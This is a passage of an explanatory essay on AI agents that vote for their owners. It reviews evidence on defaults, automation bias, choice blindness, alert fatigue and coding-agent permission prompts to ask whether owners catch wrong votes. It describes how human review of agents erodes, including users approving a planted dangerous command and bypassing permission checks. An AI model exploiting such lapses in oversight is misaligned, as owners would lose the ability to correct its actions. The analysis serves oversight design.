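In their 2024 paper, Choi and his co-authors measured the long-run effect on saving at nine firms that introduced automatic policies between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Four firms introduced automatic enrolment alone, which raised saving by an average of 0.6% of income. Two firms that already had automatic enrolment added automatic escalation, under which the contribution rises on set dates unless the employee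 refuses. This raised saving by another 0.2% of income. Three firms introduced both together, which raised saving by 0.8% of income. The average increase across the nine firms was 0.6% of income, compared with 2.6% if projected from the first year alone.

The shortfall has several causes. Employees without automatic enrolment raised their own contributions over time, and many employees with automatic escalation refused the increases. Some employees left before they had worked long enough to keep their employer's contributions, and people who changed jobs withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts. So the 0.6% measures how much more money ends up saved, not how many people keep a default, and it reflects job changes and withdrawals that have no counterpart in voting.

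Slow savers can catch up because their decision stays open for years, but Ana's override window closes after 48 hours and the association doesn't reopen the count later. The savings results therefore don't show that default votes will also matter less in the long run. For a single vote, the early gap in participation is the better guide to the default's effect.

### How large default effects are

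Jachimowicz and colleagues gathered 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out defaults, covering 73,675 people. The average difference was 0.68 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary). In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no choice, uptake was 27 percentage points higher when people had to opt out.

In a simple model of voting, a share k of people keep any default and the rest choose what they prefer. If a share q of the rest prefer "yes", the share of all people who end up with "yes" is k + (1 − k)q when "yes" is the default and (1 − k)q when "no" is. The difference is k, whatever the value of q. The 27-point difference in the average study would then imply that 27% of people keep a default whatever they prefer and that the other 73% change one that doesn't suit them.

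A correction rate of 73% for default votes is hard to believe after Habermolt, where only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. One likely reason for the difference is that researchers usually make sure participants see the choice, whereas owners of AI agents can miss it. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no systematic difference between field and laboratory experiments, which is some evidence against this explanation. But a field experiment can also give people a form they have to fill in.

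The effects also varied very widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect and two showed the reverse. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller effects on environmental choices, though the environmental result was less certain. Two trained raters also judged how far each study's default worked through ease, endorsement or endowment. Effects were larger where the raters thought the default worked through endorsement or endowment, although the result for endowment weakened under a stricter statistical test. Ease made no detectable difference.

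Effort may still matter, because the raters inferred people's reasons from descriptions of the studies, and the studies seldom varied how hard it was to leave the default. In real institutions, that difficulty varies a great deal. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. Even together, these factors left most of the variation between studies unexplained, so nobody could use the results to forecast an override rate for a new voting system.

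### The dispute over nudges

In 2022 some researchers came to doubt whether nudges work at all. A nudge changes how people encounter a choice but leaves every option open. Defaults, reminders, clearer labels and smaller plates are all nudges. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications on many kinds of nudge and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. The problem is publication bias, because the average of published results will be too high if researchers publish their successful experiments but not their failed ones.

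Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that combines several statistical models of publication bias. The average effect fell to 0.04. They found evidence that the average effect was zero for nudges that provide information or assistance. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, the class to which Mertens and colleagues assign defaults, the average was 0.12 and the evidence for an effect was inconclusive.

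| What the analysis pooled | Average effect as published | After correction for missing studies |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults only, 58 comparisons | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Nudges of all kinds, 447 effects | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Nudges that change the structure of a choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |

The correction in the first row raises the estimate because Jachimowicz and colleagues' test suggested that studies with large effects were missing. They used an older method and warn against relying on such tests when results vary as much as theirs did. The first row therefore can't show whether Maier and colleagues' correction would also shrink the estimated effect of defaults. The third row can't show this either, because it mixes defaults with other changes.

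Individual effects can also be far from zero when their average is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reran the models used by Maier and colleagues and by a second team, whose corrected average was −0.01. Both models implied that true effects varied widely. Among the effects in the expected direction, the mean was 0.26 in one model and 0.44 in the other. The overall averages were near zero because both models assumed a symmetrical spread, which requires many unpublished negative effects. The published results would look much the same if most nudges had weak positive effects and a few had strong ones.

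Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, had already argued that the average was a poor summary of such lopsided and highly varied results, and Data Colada, a blog on research methods, had objected to pooling such different studies at all. Maier and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They wrote in their original letter that some nudges may work even where the average effect is zero, and in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* they call the variation between studies an important issue. How much a policymaker can learn from the average remains in dispute. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, have since applied a correction for publication bias to climate measures, but they too cover more than defaults.

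The evidence for default effects holds whichever side of this dispute is right. Automatic enrolment raised participation among new employees by 48 percentage points in the company Madrian and Shea studied, and Choi and his co-authors still found an effect on saving after deducting everything they could think of. The dispute is a good reason to distrust any claim that defaults have a typical strength, but it doesn't suggest that owners will freely override their agents.

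### When people leave

Many employees reject automatic escalation of their pension contributions, even when it is the default. In 21 pension plans that Choi and his co-authors examined, only 43% of employees accepted the first scheduled increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Each increase takes more out of their pay, which gives them a clear reason to act. Choi and his co-authors contrast this with an earlier estimate of 85% acceptance, which came mostly from data that ended before the first increase was due. Employees who had agreed to escalation might still have refused the increase when it came. Similarly, high enrolment with AI agents would be weak evidence that owners accept the agents' votes.

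Employees resist the same increase more in some plans than in others. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, about 60% of employees accepted it in each of the first three years. Choi and his co-authors suggest that the escalation date may have been more prominent in the plans they studied. If they are right, a notice that makes a default hard to overlook could lead many more people to leave it. But prominent notices don't always change what people do. When the Netherlands created its national donor register in 1998, it sent more than 12 million letters to a population of under 16 million, and according to Johnson and Goldstein the share of people consenting did not change. Deciding about organ donation means thinking about something unpleasant, and people can postpone it, whereas an escalation date affects their pay immediately.

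How long people spend deciding also matters. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, and a pooled analysis that added four pilot studies. Defaults that favoured a desired action, such as donating, had a clear advantage when people decided quickly, but a trivial one or none when they took longer. A 48-hour override window doesn't guarantee that people will spend longer deciding. Ana might notice the message on the second day and decide in five seconds.

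Strong preferences should also weaken defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that this may explain why defaults had less effect on environmental choices than on consumer ones, since people may hold firmer views on the environment. They did not directly measure how strongly people felt, so this remains a hypothesis. If it holds for AI agents, owners would be most likely to correct votes on questions they have cared about for years, where the agent probably also has the most evidence of their views. On questions where owners have only a mild preference, the agent would be more likely to vote wrongly and the owner less likely to correct it.

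### How far this applies to an agent's vote

A saving default is usually the same for every new employee, whereas an AI agent tries to fit its vote to one person. Jachimowicz and colleagues mention such "tailor-made" defaults only as a subject for future research. If the votes fit well, fewer people have a reason to override them, so a low override rate wouldn't by itself show that the default strongly influenced people.

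But fitting a default to a person may also make them less willing to leave it when it doesn't suit them. An employee can guess that her employer didn't choose a 3% pension contribution with her in mind. Ana knows that her agent used her own answers and past votes, so she has some reason to assume its vote suits her, and she will be right most of the time if the agent is good. The recommendation account therefore predicts a stronger default effect for an agent's vote than for a pension, and the strongest effect for an agent with a long record of being right.

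The private consequences differ too. An employee's choice always determines what happens to her own pay, but Ana's vote changes the result only if the other members are almost evenly divided. If each of the other 99 is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest, she has about an 8% chance of deciding the sale. If each has a 60% chance of supporting it, her chance falls to about 1.3%. If keeping the building is worth $1,000 to her, overriding the misvote is worth about $80 in the first case and $13 in the second. In an electorate of a million, she would have less than one chance in a thousand of deciding the result, even if the contest were perfectly balanced. People who neglect their own pensions are unlikely to put much effort into correcting votes when they gain so little from it.

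Ana would also have fewer reminders of a mistake than a pension saver, who sees the contribution taken out of every pay packet. If her agent's mistaken vote is on the losing side, it changes nothing she can see, and if it is on the winning side, the sale looks like the other members' decision.

Each vote is new, which has mixed effects on whether people keep the default. An employee who settles on a contribution can leave it alone for years, but Ana has to read and judge each proposal to decide for herself, so keeping the default takes less effort every time. However, people become attached to arrangements they have lived with, and they have had little time to become attached to a vote cast yesterday. In their instructions to raters, Jachimowicz and colleagues treated a default as more likely to feel like the status quo if it was long-standing or if its subject was unfamiliar. An agent's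 vote on a technical proposal would be recent but on an unfamiliar subject, so the two factors would point in opposite directions.

Some differences should make an agent's vote easier to override than a pension default. Opting out of a pension can mean losing the employer's contribution, which in Britain rose from 1% to 3% of income as the minimum default went up, whereas Ana loses no subsidy by overriding her agent. Political questions can also involve loyalties that choosing an investment fund doesn't, and some people want to speak for themselves even when an agent represents them accurately, as participants in Anthis and colleagues' study did. Campaigners also have a reason to tell voters to check their agents, at least when they expect the corrections to help their side.

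The default is likely to be strongest on routine or technical proposals, where few people have a firm view, nobody is campaigning and reading the papers takes an hour. It should be weakest on familiar disputes that people have already thought about. An operator who tested override rights only on a famous controversy could therefore greatly overestimate how often owners would use them.

A non-binding trial of the kind Hidalgo proposes could test the three explanations separately. The organisers could randomly vary whether an override took one click or several, whether the notice attributed the vote to Ana's agent or to the association's committee, and whether it announced a vote already cast or one still planned. They would also need a group who voted with no default. Without that group, they could see how often each version changed members' votes, but not whether the changes brought the votes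 closer to what members wanted.

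## Whether people notice that an agent's vote is wrong

Even an owner with no bias towards the default will leave a wrong vote in place if she doesn't realise it is wrong. Recognising the error is the third of the five steps of an override. Suppose Ana has opened the notice and is reading that her agent voted to sell the association's building. Psychologists studied people in her position long before AI agents existed, usually by giving them a machine that is nearly always right and counting how often they caught its mistakes.

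### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong output although other evidence contradicts it. Ana would make an error of commission if she read in the proposal that the buyer will evict the tenants, which she opposes, and still let the vote for the sale stand. An owner whose agent has a warning light like Sylvia's would make an error of omission if she missed a wrong vote because the light had stayed off.

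Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared how people performed on a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students each flew eight short flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. A hundred events in all required them to press a button. Half of the students had the aid, which announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges never were. The aid stayed silent at six events and gave wrong instructions at six other points.

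Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on their screen, and only one student ignored all six wrong instructions.

On average, the students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Telling Ana that her agent gets one vote in twenty wrong may therefore do little to make her check, since the students assumed a much higher error rate and mostly obeyed anyway. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is a concern for voting agents, because people would use them to off-load some of the work.

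Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. A voting agent could likewise make more of a person's votes match her views while adding some mistakes that she would not have made herself.

Skitka tried several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction had no effect, and neither did telling students that they must check each instruction or giving them a partner to help them watch. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from an average of 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but didn't help them notice unannounced events. A line in Ana's notice asking her to check the vote carefully would probably help as little as "Verify" did.

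*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) attributes both kinds of error to how people divide their attention. People who have several things to do at once, experts as well as novices, pay less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling. On this account, Ana should do better than the students because she can read the notice with nothing else to do, though she may be distracted if she reads it on her phone while waiting for a bus.

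### Checking an AI's suggestions

More recent experiments let people check a machine's answers without flying a plane at the same time. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and people had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models make.

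People caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as a confused digit, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category in the same table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. How often people notice a wrong vote probably varies in the same way. If Ana told her agent last week to vote against the sale, she will easily notice that it voted in favour. She is less likely to notice a wrong vote if she has to understand a clause on page nine to see the problem.

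Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites as evidence of automation bias. But the extra work also discouraged them from rejecting correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), although the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' other characteristics. If the association made members give a reason for every override, it should expect fewer justified overrides and fewer mistaken ones, and it couldn't know in advance which effect would matter more.

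Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a 75 pence bonus if they finished among the most accurate tenth, and it made no clear difference. The bonus was small, but even a larger one can't help people apply a rule they don't understand, or help voters judge a technical proposal they don't understand.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples on their own and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their judgement of whether the sample was above or below a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and gave up a correct judgement in 38 because the AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't make these errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of 9.0% in one group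 and 3.9% in the other.

These rates aren't comparable to the students' 65%, although they look far better. The 38 cases are about 7% of all the experts' assessments, including those in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. If the AI had been wrong in a fifth of the assessments, the experts would have accepted about a third of its mistakes. Likewise, if owners accept a misvote in only 7% of votes, we can't tell what share of misvotes they accept without knowing how many of the votes were misvotes. The comparison with the military academy also covered only errors of commission, because participants had no chance to correct anything before they saw a suggestion.

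Knowing the subject seems to help. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and all four of the latter tested experts on the kind of task they do at work. Ana knows better than anyone what she wants, but she may know very little about property law.

### Why rare mistakes are easier to miss

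Beck and colleagues scored each person on seven figures, four of which were wrong. Nobody would keep an agent that was wrong that often, so owners will come across mistakes much less often, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in a visual search. People missed the target 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the trials, and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them.

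According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, the usual explanation is that people who seldom find anything give up sooner, so they inspect less of the picture, answer faster and miss more. Professionals also miss more when targets are rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases of breast cancer and 50 healthy cases to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which were cancers. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during the normal work.

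Owners may therefore catch a smaller share of a more accurate agent's misvotes. If owners missed misvotes at the rates Wolfe and colleagues measured, an agent that got half of 10,000 votes wrong would leave 350 misvotes in the count, and an agent that got 1% wrong would leave 30. The second agent would make a fiftieth as many mistakes but leave about a twelfth as many in the count.

A better agent can leave more misvotes in the count, but only if the share that owners miss rises faster than the number of misvotes falls. If an improvement cut the misvotes from 200 to 100 while the share that owners missed rose from 40% to 90%, the number left in the count would rise from 80 to 90. But if owners already miss more than half, halving the misvotes must help, because the share they miss can't double. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people missed 69% of the errors that required them to understand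 the rules, so a better agent should still mean fewer misvotes in the count, at least for difficult proposals.

The share of wrong votes that owners catch can also fall without owners becoming less attentive, because developers will probably fix the obvious mistakes first. Suppose an agent casts 100 wrong votes, 50 of them as easy to spot as a wrong digit and 50 that owners can spot only if they understand the proposal. At Beck and colleagues' rates, owners would spot about 57% of them. If developers eliminated all the easy ones, owners would spot about 31% of the rest. An operator who tracked only that percentage would think that owners were paying less attention.

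The effect may be weaker when people read one short notice than when they search a cluttered picture, because there is only one thing to judge. But if it does occur, it will be hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was mixing in bursts of trials where targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also made them report more targets that weren't there. An operator could copy this by sending owners practice notices with known mistakes, but would then have to expect owners to override more correct votes.

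### Defending an answer one never gave

The people in these experiments had something external to check against, such as a gauge or a table, whereas Ana mainly has to compare the vote with her own opinion. Experiments on choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice that a choice they are shown differs from the one they made, suggest that this comparison is often no easier.

For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked people in two Swedish cities during the 2010 election campaign how far they agreed with 12 statements that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as "Gasoline taxes should be increased". For 113 of them, the experimenter filled in a second sheet with answers that favoured the opposite side while they wrote, then secretly stuck it over the first. These people then had to explain some of the answers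 on the sheet. They corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed. For the rest, they often argued knowledgeably for a position they had rejected a few minutes earlier. Those who made corrections thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected a trick.

The experimenter then added up the answers, and 92% of people accepted a total that put them in the wrong political camp. When they stated their voting intention again, they had moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the altered answers on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with 1.7 in a group whose answers were unaltered. One in ten switched from one coalition to the other, and another 19% went from a clear preference to being undecided. Hall and colleagues' best-known figure, that 48% were willing to consider changing sides, is less informative because it includes 12% who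 were undecided both before and after.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017) repeated the experiment before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, once face to face and once online with about 3,000 people. In 2016, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (*Depolarizing American voters*, 2020) asked Americans to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on traits such as courage and experience, then moved their answers towards the middle.

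| Experiment | Altered answers that people noticed or corrected | Effect on wider political choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, on paper | 22% | Voting intention moved towards the altered answers |
| Argentina, face to face | 40% | Nobody switched candidate |
| Argentina, online | 45% | No significant change in voting intention |
| United States, on paper | 12% | No change in ratings of the candidates' competence |
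| United States, online | 41% | No change in preference between the candidates |

The Swedish effect on voting intention looks fragile. Some of the Argentinians said they felt too strongly about the other party to vote for it, or that the questions had left out what they cared about. Around half of the Swedes who resisted also mentioned their ideology or how they had voted before. Party loyalty gives people another basis for deciding when their answers point the other way. But an agent mostly votes on single questions, where loyalty may offer less guidance. In all five experiments, people missed more than half of the changes to their answers on single questions.

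Strandberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why Americans corrected more answers online. People can easily believe that a website has made an error, but they don't expect answers on paper to change. The online participants also reviewed their answers silently instead of defending them aloud, and were asked to take a second look. Ana's situation is similar, since she knows that her agent chose the vote and that it can be wrong, so about 40% is a more reasonable guess for her than 12%. However, all of these participants had answered the same question minutes before. If the sale is new to Ana, she has no earlier answer to compare with the agent's.

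An association also can't count on its keenest members to notice. In Sweden, people who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views corrected no more answers than others did. In Argentina, having a strong opinion on the particular statement did help. People there also reported less confidence in the altered answers, even when they hadn't asked to change them. A notice could therefore ask Ana how sure she is that the vote reflects her view, and a low score would be a reason to look again.

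False answers can also change what people think. In two experiments reported in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found that people's attitudes moved towards answers they had never given, and the change was still there a week later. In his doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg finds that the reasons people invent for the false answers play an important part in the change.

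An agent would give Ana a vote and a fluent reason for it. Reading someone else's argument may commit her less than inventing her own, so the effect could be weaker than in these experiments. The experiments still suggest that the notice shouldn't ask owners to write down why they agreed with the vote. That request would be meant to make them think, but it might persuade them that the vote was right.

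If Ana comes to favour the sale only because of the notice, but would have opposed it after considering the question without the agent's help, the vote is still a misvote. Yet she would sincerely say that the agent got it right. Researchers therefore can't detect this kind of error by surveying people about whether their agent represented them accurately, as Anthis and colleagues did.

### When distrust does harm

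People can also trust an algorithm too little. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Dietvorst and others found that people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it did better than humans overall. This effect, called algorithm aversion, suggests that one obviously wrong vote could make Ana check her agent much more closely or stop using it.

Beck and colleagues gave half of their participants three wrong figures at the start and the other half three correct ones, and found no meaningful difference in how the two groups handled the rest. Some participants may not have realised that the first three were wrong. Ana might also not realise when her agent's votes are wrong, in which case the mistakes wouldn't reduce her trust in it.

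In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A right to override an agent's vote might reassure people in the same way and so persuade more of them to let an agent vote, whether or not they ever check what it does.

Distrust makes people reject more of a machine's output, including correct output. In Beck and colleagues' study, participants with a negative attitude to AI caught more errors, rejected more correct figures and were more accurate overall. But more than half of the figures were wrong, so distrust was bound to improve accuracy. It may not do so when an agent is usually right.

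On a yes-or-no question, overriding a correct vote creates a wrong one. As before, let e be the misvote rate, c the correction rate and f the rate at which people override correct votes. Overrides reduce the number of wrong votes in the count only if

e·c > (1 − e)·f

Growing distrust of agents can reduce errors in the final count if the agents are often wrong, but add errors if they are usually right. Suppose distrust raises the share of wrong votes that people correct (c) from 30% to 60%, and the share of right votes that they mistakenly change (f) from 0.5% to 3%. If the agents get 20% of votes wrong, the share of wrong votes in the final count falls from 14.4% to 10.4%. If they get only 5% wrong, it rises from 4.0% to 4.9%.

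Needless overrides are most likely when a correct vote looks wrong. One figure in Beck and colleagues' study was correct, but people could only tell if they knew there are two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and just 21% judged it correctly. Similarly, a member who wants cheaper housing might see that her agent voted against an "affordable homes" proposal and reverse the vote without reading far enough to learn that the proposal would reduce the number of flats.

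### What the notice could show

The simplest notice gives only the agent's vote, with no argument for it. That is all Ana needs if she already has a view on the sale. Otherwise, she must read the proposal herself or trust the agent.

The evidence is mixed on whether adding reasons helps people notice a wrong vote. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely too much on an AI's advice, and others in which explanations reduced this because checking the answer was easier than working it out alone. The kind of reason should therefore matter a great deal. Ana can check both claims in a minute if the agent writes, "You said in March that you want to keep the workshop, and the buyer has agreed to keep it." She can't check a reason such as "The sale will secure the association's future", which is therefore more likely to win her agreement than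 to expose a mistake.

Even checkable reasons can mislead if the agent picks them. An agent that has misunderstood Ana will tend to quote the remarks that fit its misunderstanding, and each quotation will be accurate. She may also think she understands the proposal when she doesn't. *Trusting the Tool* mentions recent research on knowledge work in which fluent AI assistance made people feel strongly that they understood, while they learned the least.

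The notice could instead present the strongest case against the agent's vote. This would give Ana the facts that the agent's reasons leave out, and might help her notice the errors that people find hardest to spot, which are those that depend on understanding the proposal. But a fluent opposing case could also lead her to override a correct vote. The Swedish participants found good arguments for whichever side they thought they had taken, so there is little reason to expect people to find the opposing case convincing only when it is right. By the inequality above, this kind of notice suits an agent that is often wrong better than one that rarely is.

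The last option is to ask Ana a question before showing her the agent's vote. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before they see it. Answering first also gives Ana her own answer to compare with the agent's, which she lacked in the comparison with the choice-blindness experiments. The same procedure can serve as a blind check for auditing agents. But forming an opinion on every proposal is the work the agent was supposed to save her, so designers would have to ask only about some votes or keep the question short. For instance, they might ask whether she would keep the building if it meant higher fees, and compare her answer with the agent's vote.

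People who answer first can still be swayed by bad advice. The medical experts made their own estimates before they saw the AI's and still abandoned 38 correct judgements. Ana's answer would protect her better if the association counted it as her vote unless she changed it after seeing the agent's choice.

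## What repeated notifications do to attention

Suppose Ana's association makes ten decisions a week, and her agent votes on all of them and sends her a notice each time. She would receive 520 notices a year. If the agent got 5% of its votes wrong, 26 of those notices would give her a reason to act. If checking a notice took two minutes, she would spend about 40 minutes checking for each wrong vote she found, even if she caught them all.

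Repeated notifications can wear down a user's attention in several ways. She may get used to notices that look alike and stop taking them in, which psychologists call habituation. She may learn that most notices don't matter and assume the next one won't either. Notices also reach her while she is busy, so she dismisses them to get back to what she was doing. Eventually she may mute them or tell the agent to stop asking.

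Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person receives more requests to approve or review something. It is easy to confuse with the problem of people never opening some messages. A clearer subject line or sending it at a better time of day might help if Ana leaves a notice unopened, but neither will help if she opens it and taps "approve" without reading. Either way, a misvote stays in the count, but the operator's records show no response in the first case and apparent agreement in the second.

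### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Clinic software warns doctors when a drug they are about to prescribe could react badly with another drug or set off an allergy. A doctor overrides the alert by ignoring it and prescribing the drug anyway, whereas Ana has to act on a notice to override a vote. Doctors who override nearly every alert therefore resemble owners who override hardly any votes, because both rarely act on the notifications they receive.

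*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides were justified, because clinicians often have information about a patient that the software lacks. So the rates don't show how often clinicians missed something important.

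Ancker and colleagues also studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. Over three and a half years, they received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. The acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (14% instead of 20%, for example). It was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year.

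The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference, so being busy doesn't seem to explain the result. Clinicians also didn't clearly tire of particular messages. The clinics introduced six reminders during the study, and only the one for flu vaccine got a strong early response that then fell away. Many patients had probably received that vaccine elsewhere by the end of the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, and Ancker and colleagues mention another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

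An operator could win back some attention by changing how a notice looks if people mainly tire of a familiar message, but a new design won't help for long if they ignore notices because most contain nothing useful. The New York results favour the second explanation, although some of the overrides may have been reasonable. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. Some of those who kept overriding had presumably made a sound decision the first time and saw no reason to reconsider it. Ana might likewise ignore the second and third reminders about the sale because she had already checked the vote.

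One remedy is to send fewer alerts. Ancker and colleagues describe a hospital that retired irrelevant drug alerts, after which its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the pharmacists paid more attention. Suppose they had received 1,000 alerts and acted on 70. If the hospital removed 500 that they always ignored, they would still act on 70, but the override rate would fall to 86%. The comparison was also only before and after, with no second hospital, so the rate might have fallen anyway. Other remedies include ranking alerts by severity and suppressing those that a doctor usually ignores. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, single-site studies have shown only that these are feasible.

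A small study, also cited by Ancker and colleagues, provides more useful evidence. Experts judged whether overrides of alerts about warfarin, a blood thinner, were appropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of unimportant alerts that had appeared at the same time. But the review behind the 49–96% range found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. The evidence therefore gives reason to worry that trivial notices will hide an important one that arrives with them. It gives less support to the idea that any increase in volume makes people careless.

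Timing also matters. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another purpose. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitors, covers 48 studies that looked at alerts, and 30 of them found mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff disabled or avoided certain alarms because earlier experience had shown that nurses couldn't cope with them. An owner who mutes her agent has made a similar choice, and improving the wording of its notices won't help because they no longer reach her.

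### Approving a coding agent's actions

Doctors dismiss warnings about their own decisions. Users of coding agents are more like Ana, because they review what an AI proposes to do for them. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on its user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked by default for permission before running commands or changing files. Work continued only after the user responded, so the main danger was that she would approve without reading.

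Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The fall is steep, but most testers missed the command even at the start. About 83% approved it early on, and about 95% did later. If the same held for voting, an operator who cut Ana's notices to a handful would raise her chance of noticing a glaring mistake from about one in twenty to one in six. The testers may already have been in the habit of clicking through prompts when they arrived, in which case someone without that habit would catch more than the early figure suggests.

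There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic published the study in support of its own decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check. The study didn't involve voting, and the testers worked in a test environment where a dangerous command threatened nothing they owned. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, so they might have been more careful than usual or assumed that an odd request was part of the exercise. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who saw the command after 50 prompts may have been less careful from the beginning.

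In ordinary use, people approved 97% of single permission requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful user might also approve nearly all of them. The 97% is more suspicious because users rejected 39% of the plans in which Claude Code set out how it would carry out a whole task, so they evidently don't agree to everything the agent proposes. But the gap between the two rates doesn't measure attention, because a plan gives people more to disagree with. A user can reject a safe plan because she would prefer a different approach.

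By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let practically any command run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. The approval rate leaves out these unreviewed commands because it covers only the requests that people still receive. Similarly, if the most impatient owners muted their voting agents, the average notice might appear to get more attention, because only the more patient owners would still receive them.

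*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, which some did to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to make an informed decision. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains. A notice that reads "Your agent voted yes on Proposal 14" would be just as uninformative. Because the paper covers only reported problems, its figures can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to them.

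Programmers report the same habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use such agents at work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent.

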